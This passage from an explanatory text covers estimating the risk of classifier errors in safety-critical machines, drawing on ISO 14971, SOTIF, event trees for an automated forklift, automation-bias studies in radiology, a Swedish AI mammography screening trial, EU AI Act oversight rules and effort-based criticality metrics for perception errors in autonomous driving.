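ISO 14971 differs from the other two schemes because the probability of the error itself can enter the rating. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) is the third edition, which the organisation reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The manufacturer may split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. *Medical Devices* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), the Indian edition of ISO's guidance, gives the example of an electrical device with a damaged wire. The insulation cracks (1 in 100) and falls off (1 in 10), and the user turns the device on (1 in 10) and then removes the cover (1 in 10). Multiplying these four probabilities gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2, the probability that the user then touches the wire and is harmed, is 1 in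 10 for discomfort, 1 in 100 for a burn and 1 in 1,000 for death. The same hazardous situation therefore carries three risks, each found by multiplying P1 by P2, and the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

The same calculation works for a classifier. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, describes a chain in which faulty software displays the wrong medicine, and a patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. Suppose the software identifies tablets from photographs and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and a nurse overlooks 1 in 10 of those mistakes. P1 is then 1 in 10,000. If 1 patient in 100 reacts badly to the wrong tablet, the probability of harm is 1 in a million per tablet. On a ward where 1 patient in 10 would react badly, it is 1 in 100,000. It is also 1 in 100,000 if 1 patient in 100 would react badly but the patients are at home, where no nurse checks the tablet.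 Either change moves the risk from "remote" to "occasional" on the guidance's example scale, although the classifier's error rate is the same.

If the manufacturer can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance suggests setting the other to 1. With no data on how patients react, the risk from the tablet software on the ward would be at most 1 in 10,000. This helps when the result is clearly negligible or clearly too high, but for results in between, the manufacturer needs better data.

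Engineers cannot estimate a probability for some faults. The guidance gives the example of a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. Tablet software that always misreads one brand has a similar fault. The guidance advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing such faults, and to judge the risk by severity alone where they cannot estimate a probability.

### What makes an error likelier and what makes it dangerous

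Low sun through the loading bay door can blind the truck's camera. In SOTIF terms, the glare is a triggering condition because it activates a weakness in the classifier and makes a miss more likely. If nobody is in the truck's path, the miss does no harm. A short distance between the truck and a person doesn't necessarily make the classifier worse, but it leaves less time to recover from a miss.

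A refinement of the SOTIF model sorts the conditions of a scene by these two roles. One distinction is whether a condition affects what the sensors record, and the other is whether it affects the step from wrong behaviour to harm. For the truck, the four combinations look like this:

| | Affects whether wrong behaviour leads to harm | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the camera image** | A dim aisle, which also hides the person from the driver | The colour of the person's jacket |
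| **Does not affect the image** | Worn tyres, which lengthen the stopping distance | The colour of the truck's seat |

Engineers use this sorting to decide which details they need at each stage. They can leave out the jacket when rating severity, but they must include the tyres. The jacket and the lighting matter when they investigate why the classifier missed someone. A condition that affects the image is only a possible trigger, since the classifier may miss the person whatever colour the jacket is.

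A dim aisle is especially dangerous because it does both things at once. Two separate conditions can have the same effect if they tend to occur together. Suppose glare is present in 10 per cent of the truck's encounters with people, and another 10 per cent, which may or may not be the same ones, happen at a dangerously short distance. The classifier misses 5 per cent of people in glare and 0.1 per cent otherwise. Overall it misses 0.59 per cent, or 59 people in 10,000 encounters, however the two conditions overlap. The number of dangerous misses depends heavily on the overlap:

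| Glare and short distance | Misses at short distance per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Never occur together | 1 |
| Occur independently | 5.9 |
| Always occur together | 50 |

The last row is plausible for a loading bay, where the sun shines in through the same door that people step out of. An engineer who measured the effect of glare in one test and the frequency of short distances in another, then multiplied the averages, would get 5.9 and underestimate the danger by a factor of more than eight.

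The two roles also suggest different remedies. In the worst of the three cases, a blind over the door that removed all the glare would cut the dangerous misses from 50 to 1. A marked walkway that halved close encounters would cut the dangerous misses to 25. On another site, where close encounters happen mostly out of the glare, the blind would prevent few dangerous misses.

The SOTIF standard calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions, but they cannot always do so. A classifier may miss a person because of the background or a faint noise pattern that nobody can describe. Engineers can still divide the expected conditions into groups, such as day and dusk, and measure the error rate in each group without knowing what causes each error. To combine those rates, they need to know how often each group occurs.

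### The operational profile

Those frequencies come from the operational profile, the mix of situations that the machine meets in real use. If the groups do not overlap and together cover everything, the overall miss rate is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its miss rate:

overall miss rate = (share 1 × miss rate 1) + (share 2 × miss rate 2) + …

Take a detector that misses 0.1 per cent of people by day and 5 per cent at dusk. Its developers use a test set in which 95 per cent of the encounters with people happen by day:

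0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

They then install it at a site where 40 per cent of the encounters happen at dusk:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.06%

At this site the detector misses about six times as many people per encounter as it did in the test, although the detector itself hasn't changed. Both figures are correct for their own mix of encounters. Salay and colleagues warn that even an accurate estimate of a model's error rate may not match its rate in operation, and that training data may contain too few safety-critical cases because these are often rare.

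At the site, 97 per cent of the misses happen at dusk, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the developers have measured the miss rate at dusk. If the test set contained 2,000 encounters, only 100 of them would be at dusk, with 5 misses. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the dusk miss rate would then run from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Even if the daytime rate were known exactly, the overall rate at the site could lie between 0.7 and 4.6 per cent. Adding a thousand daytime pictures to the test set would hardly narrow that range.

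The engineer has to weight each condition by its share of encounters with people, rather than its share of working hours. A site manager may know that dusk takes up 40 per cent of working hours, but if the shift changes at dusk and 70 per cent of the crossings happen then, the detector misses 3.53 per cent of the people who cross. In this figure, all misses count equally. To estimate harm, the engineer also has to divide the encounters by distance, speed and load, which requires more data for each group.

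### Worst case or average

A truck that works in both the aisle and the bay may have only one braking function, so the designer must choose one required level for it. Rating the function for the more demanding place gives level e. Hauke and colleagues reason similarly about a plant with 20 emergency-stop devices and 50 drives. Nobody knows in advance where the endangered person will stand, so they calculate the failure rate for the least favourable position.

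Averaging over the truck's whole shift can give a different answer. If the truck spends 5 per cent of an eight-hour shift (24 minutes) in the bay, it meets two or three people there and two more in the aisle. That is far fewer than one every 15 minutes, so exposure is F1 and the required level is d. The lower level is reasonable because a truck that meets fewer people has fewer chances to hit one, but only as long as the truck keeps to that routine. If a dispatcher sends it to the bay for a whole day, the people there are working around a truck with level d braking where level e is required.

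An average is the right basis for predicting the number of injuries, provided the profile is accurate. Basing a requirement on the worst realistic situation is safer when the profile is uncertain or likely to change. It also costs more, so the designer may prefer to keep the truck out of the bay or use a slower one there.

Hauke and colleagues tell designers to assume the usual consequences of an accident and normal healing when they choose the severity, and to average the duration of exposure over the machine's whole period of use. Rating machines by the worst imaginable outcome would put almost all of them in S2. The Bureau of Indian Standards stresses that scenarios other than the most severe or the most probable can also matter. For example, a truck that often bruises ankles may need a different remedy from one that could, very rarely, crush someone.

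Designers can also make a risk look small by dividing situations too finely. The loading bay as a whole has high exposure, but each narrower situation within it, such as dusk in the rain with a full load during the shift change, has low exposure. If a team rates each situation separately and never adds up the exposures, the whole bay can end up with a low rating.

### Counting low exposure twice

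A related mistake is to count the same rare situation twice. In the fenced aisle, low exposure has already reduced the required level from e to d. ISO 13849-1 permits a further reduction of one level if the designer can show that the hazardous event itself has a low probability. A designer who argued that the event was improbable "because hardly anyone enters the aisle" would lower the level to c by using the same fact again.

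According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the standard now generally assumes a probability of 100 per cent for the hazardous event, and designers have to document their reasons for using anything lower. They can use reliability data or accident records of comparable machines with the same risks and safeguards. Good test scores for the truck's own classifier would be a poor reason, because the classifier is part of the safety function whose required quality the designer is trying to determine.

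A good accident record may not be enough to justify a lower level either. Hauke and colleagues discuss a machine that cuts stacks of paper, where operators regularly reach under the blade. It is rated level e, and comparable machines have few accidents. But those machines already have level e controls, so their record is no evidence that level d would be sufficient.

The same mistake can occur in a calculation. Suppose the site tolerates a missed person on one trip in 100,000, and someone is in the truck's path on one trip in 100. The classifier may then miss one person in 1,000, because

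probability of a miss on a trip = probability that a person is there × probability of missing a person who is there

A miss rate measured per trip already reflects how rarely people are present, so multiplying it by the exposure counts that rarity twice. For example, a tester replays 100,000 ordinary trips and finds that the classifier missed someone on 100 of them, or one trip in 1,000. Multiplying that rate by the exposure of one in 100 would make the truck appear to meet its target. But the trips included only about 1,000 people, so the classifier missed about one person in ten, which is a hundred times the permitted rate of one in 1,000.

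## Deciding whether a person can be counted on to prevent the harm

When the classifier misses a pedestrian for too long, the driver may still brake or the pedestrian may still jump aside. The rating schemes call this controllability or the possibility of avoidance, and engineers can use it to justify a lower risk rating. To do so, they need a reason to believe that people will react as the engineers assume.

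What a person can do depends on their role. A supervisor, such as the truck's driver, watches the machine and can override it. A professional, such as a radiologist, receives the machine's output as advice and decides what to do with it. A bystander, such as a pedestrian in the aisle, cannot control the machine and can only get out of its way. To prevent an injury, each of them has to meet every condition in their column:

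| | Supervisor (truck driver) | Professional (radiologist) | Bystander (pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notices the error** | Is watching the aisle | Examines the whole scan, including the parts that the software left unmarked | Sees or hears the truck |
| **Understands it** | Realises that the truck is not going to brake | Can tell a harmless loop in a blood vessel from a dangerous bulge | Realises that the truck is not going to stop |
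| **Has time** | Can brake before the truck is too close | Can look again before the report goes out | Can leave the path before the truck arrives |
| **Has a control that works** | Has a brake that overrides the software | Is free to reject the advice | Has room to step aside |
| **Is not misled by the same output** | Does not take the lack of an alarm as proof of a clear aisle | Forms a view of the scan independently of the software | Does not assume that the truck stops for everyone |

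False negatives are hard to notice because they produce no alarm. Some driving systems can detect when they have reached their limits and alert the driver to take over. Engineers then measure the takeover time, from the alert until the driver is in control. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 111 metres during a hypothetical takeover time of 4 seconds. But if the software classifies the road as clear when a pedestrian is on it, there is no alert, and the driver has to notice the danger unprompted. The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash noticed too late. Takeover times that researchers measure with an alarm are therefore a poor guide to how drivers will respond to a false negative.

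A driver who notices a hazard at once may still brake too late if they trust the machine to brake for them. Suppose someone steps out 8 metres ahead of a forklift travelling at 12 km/h. The driver needs 7 to 8 metres to stop, including the 5 metres the truck covers while the driver reacts, so an attentive driver can just stop in time. A driver who sees the person immediately but waits one second to see whether the truck will brake by itself uses up 3.3 metres. The remaining 4.7 metres is less than the reaction distance, so the truck hits the person still at 12 km/h.

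A machine can also have controls that are of little use. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, lists several ways this happens. An override may need approval from someone else, a warning may appear in a log but not on the operator's screen, or a stop command may leave the system in an unsafe state. For example, an emergency stop that applies full braking to a loaded forklift could make it tip.

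The pedestrian 8 metres away has 2.4 seconds before the truck arrives, and someone who steps around a corner 3 metres ahead has 0.9 seconds. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires machines with a ride-on driver to have an acoustic warning device to alert people nearby. But if the device is a horn that the driver operates, it will not warn the pedestrian unless the driver has noticed them.

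### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can directly test how people respond to a classifier's errors without endangering patients. They show radiologists wrong advice on scans whose correct reading they already know, and count how many radiologists follow it. The tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked. They were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, the radiologists chose the correct category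 about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers chose correctly 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8 per cent and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the drop may reflect how much the right advice helped. To measure the harm done by the wrong advice, researchers need to know how the same people would have read the same images without advice.

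Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Nine radiologists each read twenty brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study, and the researchers first showed them five correct AI findings to build their trust.

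Three of the readers had less than a year of experience reading brain scans. Without the software, they rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly free" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. In the group in between, the number of these ratings fell from 18 without the software to 14 with it, a change that could easily be due to chance.

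The same software also helped the inexperienced readers find 100 per cent of real aneurysms, up from 69 per cent, and all groups read faster. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a hospital that worries mainly about missed aneurysms, although a false finding can lead to an invasive examination with its own complications.

Kim and colleagues' study had three readers in each group, too few to show that experience reliably protects against automation bias. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues asked readers whether a marked spot was an aneurysm, while Dratsch and colleagues asked them to choose a category on a scale, where the right answer may be less obvious.

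A person might fail to correct an error even after recognising it. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding by the software, even if they doubted it. Many readers also assumed that the makers had tuned the product to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. This attitude would be dangerous on the truck, where missing a person is worse than raising a false alarm.

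People may follow wrong advice even after being told that a system is unreliable, as clinicians did in research on chest X-rays described in *Responsible Use*. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion". The statement questions the assumption that a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

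None of these experiments involved a driver, so they don't give the probability that a driver will brake. Kim's readers spent over two minutes on each scan with the software's help, and false findings still influenced some of them, whereas a forklift driver has a second or two to react. But a person standing in an aisle is much easier to recognise than a small bulge in an artery, so a driver who is looking ahead may do far better than a radiologist. *Responsible Use* is cautious even about applying the results to ultrasound, because nobody has yet tested specialists with deliberately wrong advice while they were scanning a patient.

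### A trial that counted missed cancers

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but not whether a system and its users do better or worse overall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, examined the overall result in Swedish breast cancer screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious places for them.

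The main measure was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This number is a closer measure of harm than the number of cancers found at screening, because a programme can find more cancers without preventing any harm if the extra ones would never have troubled the patient.

| | With AI | Without AI |
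|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity therefore came mostly from the extra detections. Some of those cancers might have appeared after the two-year period, in which case the women could still benefit later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit.

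ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the trial as showing that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent. That is too strong. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the difference may be due to chance. The trial's purpose was to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did so. The panel puts the reduction in radiologists' reading work at 44 per cent.

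This is good evidence that the whole arrangement was about as safe as two radiologists working without AI, and perhaps safer. It does not show how often a radiologist corrected the software, so the AI group could have done well because radiologists caught the software's errors or because the software made few errors that mattered. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with newly qualified readers might get a different result.

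### An event tree for the truck

To estimate how much the driver and the pedestrian reduce the risk, an engineer can draw an event tree. The tree starts from one event and branches wherever a barrier can succeed or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. The following branch, with invented numbers, leads to an injury at a quiet site.

| Step | Share of the remaining cases | Times per year |
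|---|---|---|
| A person enters the truck's path | | 20 |
| The classifier persistently misses the person | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| The truck is moving fast enough to injure | 50% | 0.01 |
| The driver fails to act | 10% | 0.001 |
| The pedestrian fails to escape | 50% | 0.0005 |

The result is 0.0005 injuries per truck a year, or one injury every two years in a fleet of 1,000. Without the last two steps, the estimate would be 0.01 per truck a year, so the engineer is relying on people to prevent 95 per cent of the injuries.

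Now suppose that the driver has come to rely on the automatic braking and fails to act in 50 per cent of these cases:

20 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 injuries a year

That is five times as many injuries, although the classifier, the truck and the site are the same.

### How reliance breaks the calculation

The multiplication is correct if each percentage describes the cases left over from the row above. So the 10 per cent has to be the driver's failure rate when the classifier has persistently missed someone and the truck is moving fast. Engineers rarely have that figure, and if they use the driver's failure rate across all encounters instead, they assume that the driver's failures are independent of the classifier's.

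A dim aisle can break this assumption by hiding a person from both the camera and the driver. Even in perfect light, the assumption fails if the driver comes to rely on the truck to stop. In the example, the truck detects 999 people out of 1,000, and a persistent miss happens about once in 50 years of operation, so a driver may work on the truck for an entire career without seeing one. After months of correct stops, drivers naturally start checking the load or looking for the next pallet while the truck is moving. When the classifier misses someone, the driver may also take the lack of braking as a sign that the aisle is clear.

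The 10 per cent could be wrong here even if it came from a careful test. If the engineers switched off the automatic braking and told drivers to watch for people, they might find that drivers failed to act in one case out of ten. That rate would be accurate for attentive drivers without automatic braking, but the rate in the tree should be for drivers who are used to having it.

Improving the classifier can therefore reduce the risk by less than expected, or even increase it. Suppose a new version halves the persistent misses to 1 in 2,000, but the drivers trust it so much that their failure rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The estimate goes up from 0.0005 to 0.00125 injuries a year. The new version would have to miss only a fifth as many people as the old one to make up for the drivers' loss of attention.

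Automatic braking still reduces injuries in this example. Without it, the driver would have to respond to all 20 people a year, not just the few that the classifier misses. If the driver fails in 10 per cent of cases, the same invented figures give 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 injuries a year, which is 200 times as many as with automatic braking and a driver who relies on it too much. The mistake is to claim the full benefit of both the braking and an attentive driver.

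The pedestrian's chance of escaping can also depend on the driver. Suppose a driver who notices the danger also sounds the horn, and pedestrians then fail to escape in 45 per cent of cases. If the driver notices nothing, the horn stays silent and they fail in 95 per cent. If the driver acts nine times out of ten, the average failure rate is still 50 per cent. But the calculation should use 95 per cent, because this branch of the tree already assumes that the driver does nothing. The estimate then rises from 0.0005 to 0.00095 injuries a year, almost double, even if the driver does not rely on the automation at all.

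### Whether to count the person at all

The best argument for counting human intervention is that people do prevent accidents, often with information that the classifier lacks. A driver may know that a colleague is working behind the next rack, and can see a person the software fails to recognise. Kim's most experienced readers rated the falsely marked places clear as many times with the software as without it. An analysis that ignored such people would treat a truck with an alert driver in a well-lit aisle the same as one that nobody was watching. It would also give no credit for better lighting or a clearer view past the mast, which might be the cheapest way to prevent an injury.

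In some systems, such as Pai's taxiing aircraft, the person does most of the work and the software only assists. Looking for No Entry signs is part of the pilots' normal task, so it would make little sense to assume that they always miss one. Relying on them is harder to justify if the camera works so well that they gradually stop looking.

The main argument against counting on a person is that the analysis most often relies on them for the task people are worst at, which is waiting through long periods of correct operation and then reacting within seconds to a rare error. An engineer can't assume that a driver who fails in 10 per cent of cases will still do so at the same rate as the machine improves. Assuming a low failure rate also makes it easy to approve a poor classifier. If the site could accept 0.0005 injuries a year, a driver failure rate of 10 per cent would allow 1 persistent miss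 in 1,000 encounters. At 50 per cent, the limit would be 1 in 5,000.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further. It draws on Green's 2022 study of policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green proposes relying on institutions instead, so that an organisation must justify and evaluate a system before using it and submit the decision to democratic review. In the warehouse example, the company would have to show that the braking worked before it bought the trucks, and could not simply tell the drivers to be careful.

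These strong objections carry less weight when the engineer has measured the figure instead of assuming it. If drivers who have used the system for months still brake in nine out of ten staged misses, the engineer has a good reason to count them. As with low exposure, the engineer must still avoid counting them twice, because people's ability to avoid the truck may already have lowered the required level for the braking.

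### What would justify a figure

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the classifier fails when the driver does not expect it. Engineers could let ordinary drivers use the truck for several weeks, then suppress the detection of a soft dummy that moves into its path. They would count how often the truck stopped before reaching the dummy. Counting the drivers' reactions is not enough, because a driver can brake too late to prevent the collision.

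The drivers should resemble those who will use the truck, including new and tired ones, and the test should use the real site's loads, lighting and speeds. Each driver can give only one or two useful results, since anyone who has just seen the truck fail will watch it closely for a while. A hundred trials with the same driver would mostly measure how well that driver performs when expecting a failure.

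The number of drivers tested limits how low a failure rate the engineer can justify. If 3 out of 30 drivers fail, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 per cent. Using the upper value raises the estimate in the event tree from 0.0005 to about 0.0013 injuries a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, the engineer needs to test 29 drivers with no failures, and to show that it is below 1 per cent, 299 drivers with no failures.

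Engineers need these tests because injury statistics would take too long to collect. At 0.0005 injuries a year, ten injuries would take an average of 20,000 years of truck operation. The mammography trial could measure its outcome directly only because it included over 100,000 women and more than one in a thousand had interval cancers. Even then, 175 interval cancers were too few to show whether AI reduced their number.

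If nobody has tested the drivers, the cautious choice is to assume that they never prevent the accident. In the example, this gives 0.005 injuries a year. If the engineer also assumes that the pedestrian never escapes, the estimate rises to 0.01. If the site can tolerate that risk, the approval does not depend on how reliable people are. If it can't, the engineer has to test the people, improve the classifier or add a barrier that does not depend on anyone's attention, such as a lower speed limit or a fence.

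A test result also needs updating. If the maker releases a better classifier, drivers may gradually pay less attention, so a figure from the first month may be too optimistic a year later. Repeating the test with drivers who have used the new version for some time would show whether this has happened.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out duties of human oversight for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

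- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The list covers most of what a supervisor or professional needs, but it does not mention time. A stop button that the driver could never reach soon enough would hardly allow effective oversight, but the developer has to work that out. The research on chest X-rays suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations that use high-risk systems must also make sure the people in charge of oversight are competent.

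These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes medical devices in this second group, so the 2028 date may apply to software that reads mammograms.

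The forklift is different because the same regulation took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the change as moving the protection to another law. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision, arguing that workers can be seriously injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is more neutral and expects the effect to depend on what the new requirements contain.

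The rest of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, has rules for supervising mobile machines that drive themselves. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, explains that such a machine must send information and alerts to its supervisor, who can stop and restart it. A driverless version of the forklift would come under these rules. The alerts would help if the truck detected a fault in its own camera, but if the classifier wrongly reported a clear floor, the supervisor would have nothing to respond to.

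Article 14 sets no minimum for how often the overseer must succeed. A developer can provide the information, the training and the stop button without knowing whether the person will prevent nine accidents out of ten or only five. Complying with the article is therefore no evidence for the 10 per cent figure in the event tree.

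## Screening recorded errors by their physical consequence

The event tree for the truck starts from an encounter in which an error could matter. Running a detector on recorded drives produces many more errors, most of them harmless. For example, nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, labeled with the true positions of objects. On its validation set, one detector missed 3,252 cars and reported 36,239 that did not exist. Watching almost 40,000 clips would take too long, so engineers need a calculation that picks out the errors that could have forced a car to brake or swerve dangerously.

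Engineers often start with time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s from 30 metres away has 2 seconds. If the detector misses that vehicle, the car may crash into it. If the vehicle is a phantom that the detector reports on an empty road, the car brakes for nothing and someone may hit it from behind. The time to collision is 2 seconds in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two dangers apart. It also doesn't account for how long the error lasts, and it assumes that both vehicles keep their speed. Two cars driving at the same speed a few metres apart have an infinite time to collision, even as the one in front starts to brake.

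Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues propose an alternative in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. They use separate measures for detections of objects that aren't there and for missed objects.

### Which objects the car could hit

The calculation first discards objects that the car could not collide with in the next five seconds. It assumes that each vehicle continues at its current velocity but may also speed up by 2 m/s², brake by 3 m/s² or move sideways by 2 m/s². The places that a vehicle could reach form an ellipse, which grows with time:

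half-width after τ seconds = half the vehicle's width + ½ × 2 m/s² × τ²

If the ellipses of the car and the object overlap at any point in the five seconds, the object stays on the list.

This test rules out very little. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the half-width after five seconds is 25.9 metres, so two cars driving side by side 50 metres apart count as a possible collision. The test also has no lane information, so it does not rule out oncoming cars on the other side of the road. Of the missed cars on nuScenes that Kaul and colleagues later rated as critical, about 90 per cent were outside the car's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres.

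They also tried a stricter test, which moves each vehicle along a single predicted path and keeps the object only if the two outlines overlap. On nuScenes, this reduced the critical misses from 2,946 to 47 and the critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. An engineer could review 47 misses in an afternoon. But the stricter test excludes a vehicle that would become dangerous only if its driver changed lanes.

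### Braking for a phantom

For each frame in which a phantom appears, the calculation finds the constant braking that would just prevent a collision if the object were real:

a = (v − u)² / (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

In this formula, v is the car's speed, u the object's speed, R the distance between them and t the reaction time of the car's system, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. The bracket in the denominator is the distance left after the car has reacted. Multiplying the average braking by the duration of the error gives the False Speed Reduction, the total speed the car would lose for no reason.

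One phantom in nuScenes stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds while the car drove at about 8 m/s. In any single frame, it required only gentle braking of 0.2 to 1.6 m/s². Over 39 frames, however, the needless braking added up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), almost the car's entire speed.

Adding up the braking gives more weight to long errors than to sudden ones. In another scene, a phantom that called for about 1.5 m/s² over 24 frames scored 17.5 m/s, while one that called for 6.4 m/s² over 3 frames scored 9.5 m/s. The shorter one causes less delay but is more likely to cause a rear-end collision or throw the load off a forklift. Engineers looking for errors that could injure someone should therefore also sort phantoms by peak braking.

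### Braking for a missed vehicle

For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues use the Maximum Deceleration Rate, the hardest braking required at any moment during the miss. Their full equation includes the object's acceleration. If the object keeps a constant speed, the formula for phantoms also applies.

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. It covers 4.5 metres in the reaction time, which leaves 35.5 metres for braking:

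a = 15² / (2 × 35.5) = 3.2 m/s²

If the detector misses the vehicle, the car keeps approaching and the necessary braking rises:

| Duration of the miss | Distance left | Braking needed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | Moderate |
| 0.5 s | 32.5 m | 4.0 m/s² | Critical |
| 1 s | 25 m | 5.5 m/s² | Critical |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | 8.7 m/s² | Imminent |
| 1.7 s | 14.5 m | 11.3 m/s² | Beyond the assumed limit of 10 m/s² |

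If the vehicle ahead were moving at 10 m/s in the same direction, the closing speed would be only 5 m/s. The car would then need to brake at 0.3 m/s² from 40 metres away, a tenth as much.

Kaul and colleagues give a real example from Argoverse 2, another public collection of recorded drives. A detector called BEVFusion, which combines a camera with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The necessary braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. That puts the miss in the moderate class, but the recorded car was not relying on this detector. A car relying on it might not have slowed down, in which case the necessary braking would have kept rising, as it does in the table.

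A driver can also steer around an obstacle. Lateral Evasion Acceleration is the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid the predicted collision. Kaul and colleagues require 2.3 metres between the centres of two cars, so a car whose centre is already 0.3 metres to one side of the obstacle's centre has to move another 2 metres sideways. If neither vehicle is already moving sideways, this takes 4 m/s² when the collision is one second away and 1 m/s² when it is two seconds away.

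Braking and steering can give very different results. For one missed vehicle on nuScenes, the braking demand reached the limit of 10 m/s², but a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. The calculation does not cover whether the next lane was free.

### How many errors were serious

The study rates a miss as critical from 4 m/s² of braking, and a phantom from 2.5 m/s of lost speed. Kaul and colleagues report that 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below these thresholds. Adding up their counts for cars and trucks gives the following breakdown for the three detection systems they tested:

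| Dataset | System | Missed vehicles | Below threshold | Phantom vehicles | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,896 | 78.0% | 59,501 | 87.5% |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 4,208 | 77.5% | 52,912 | 91.3% |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 4,552 | 74.9% | 5,637 | 90.2% |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,634 | 77.5% | 61,140 | 99.4% |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,710 | 80.6% | 117,180 | 99.6% |
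| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 9,214 | 78.2% | 8,237 | 98.6% |

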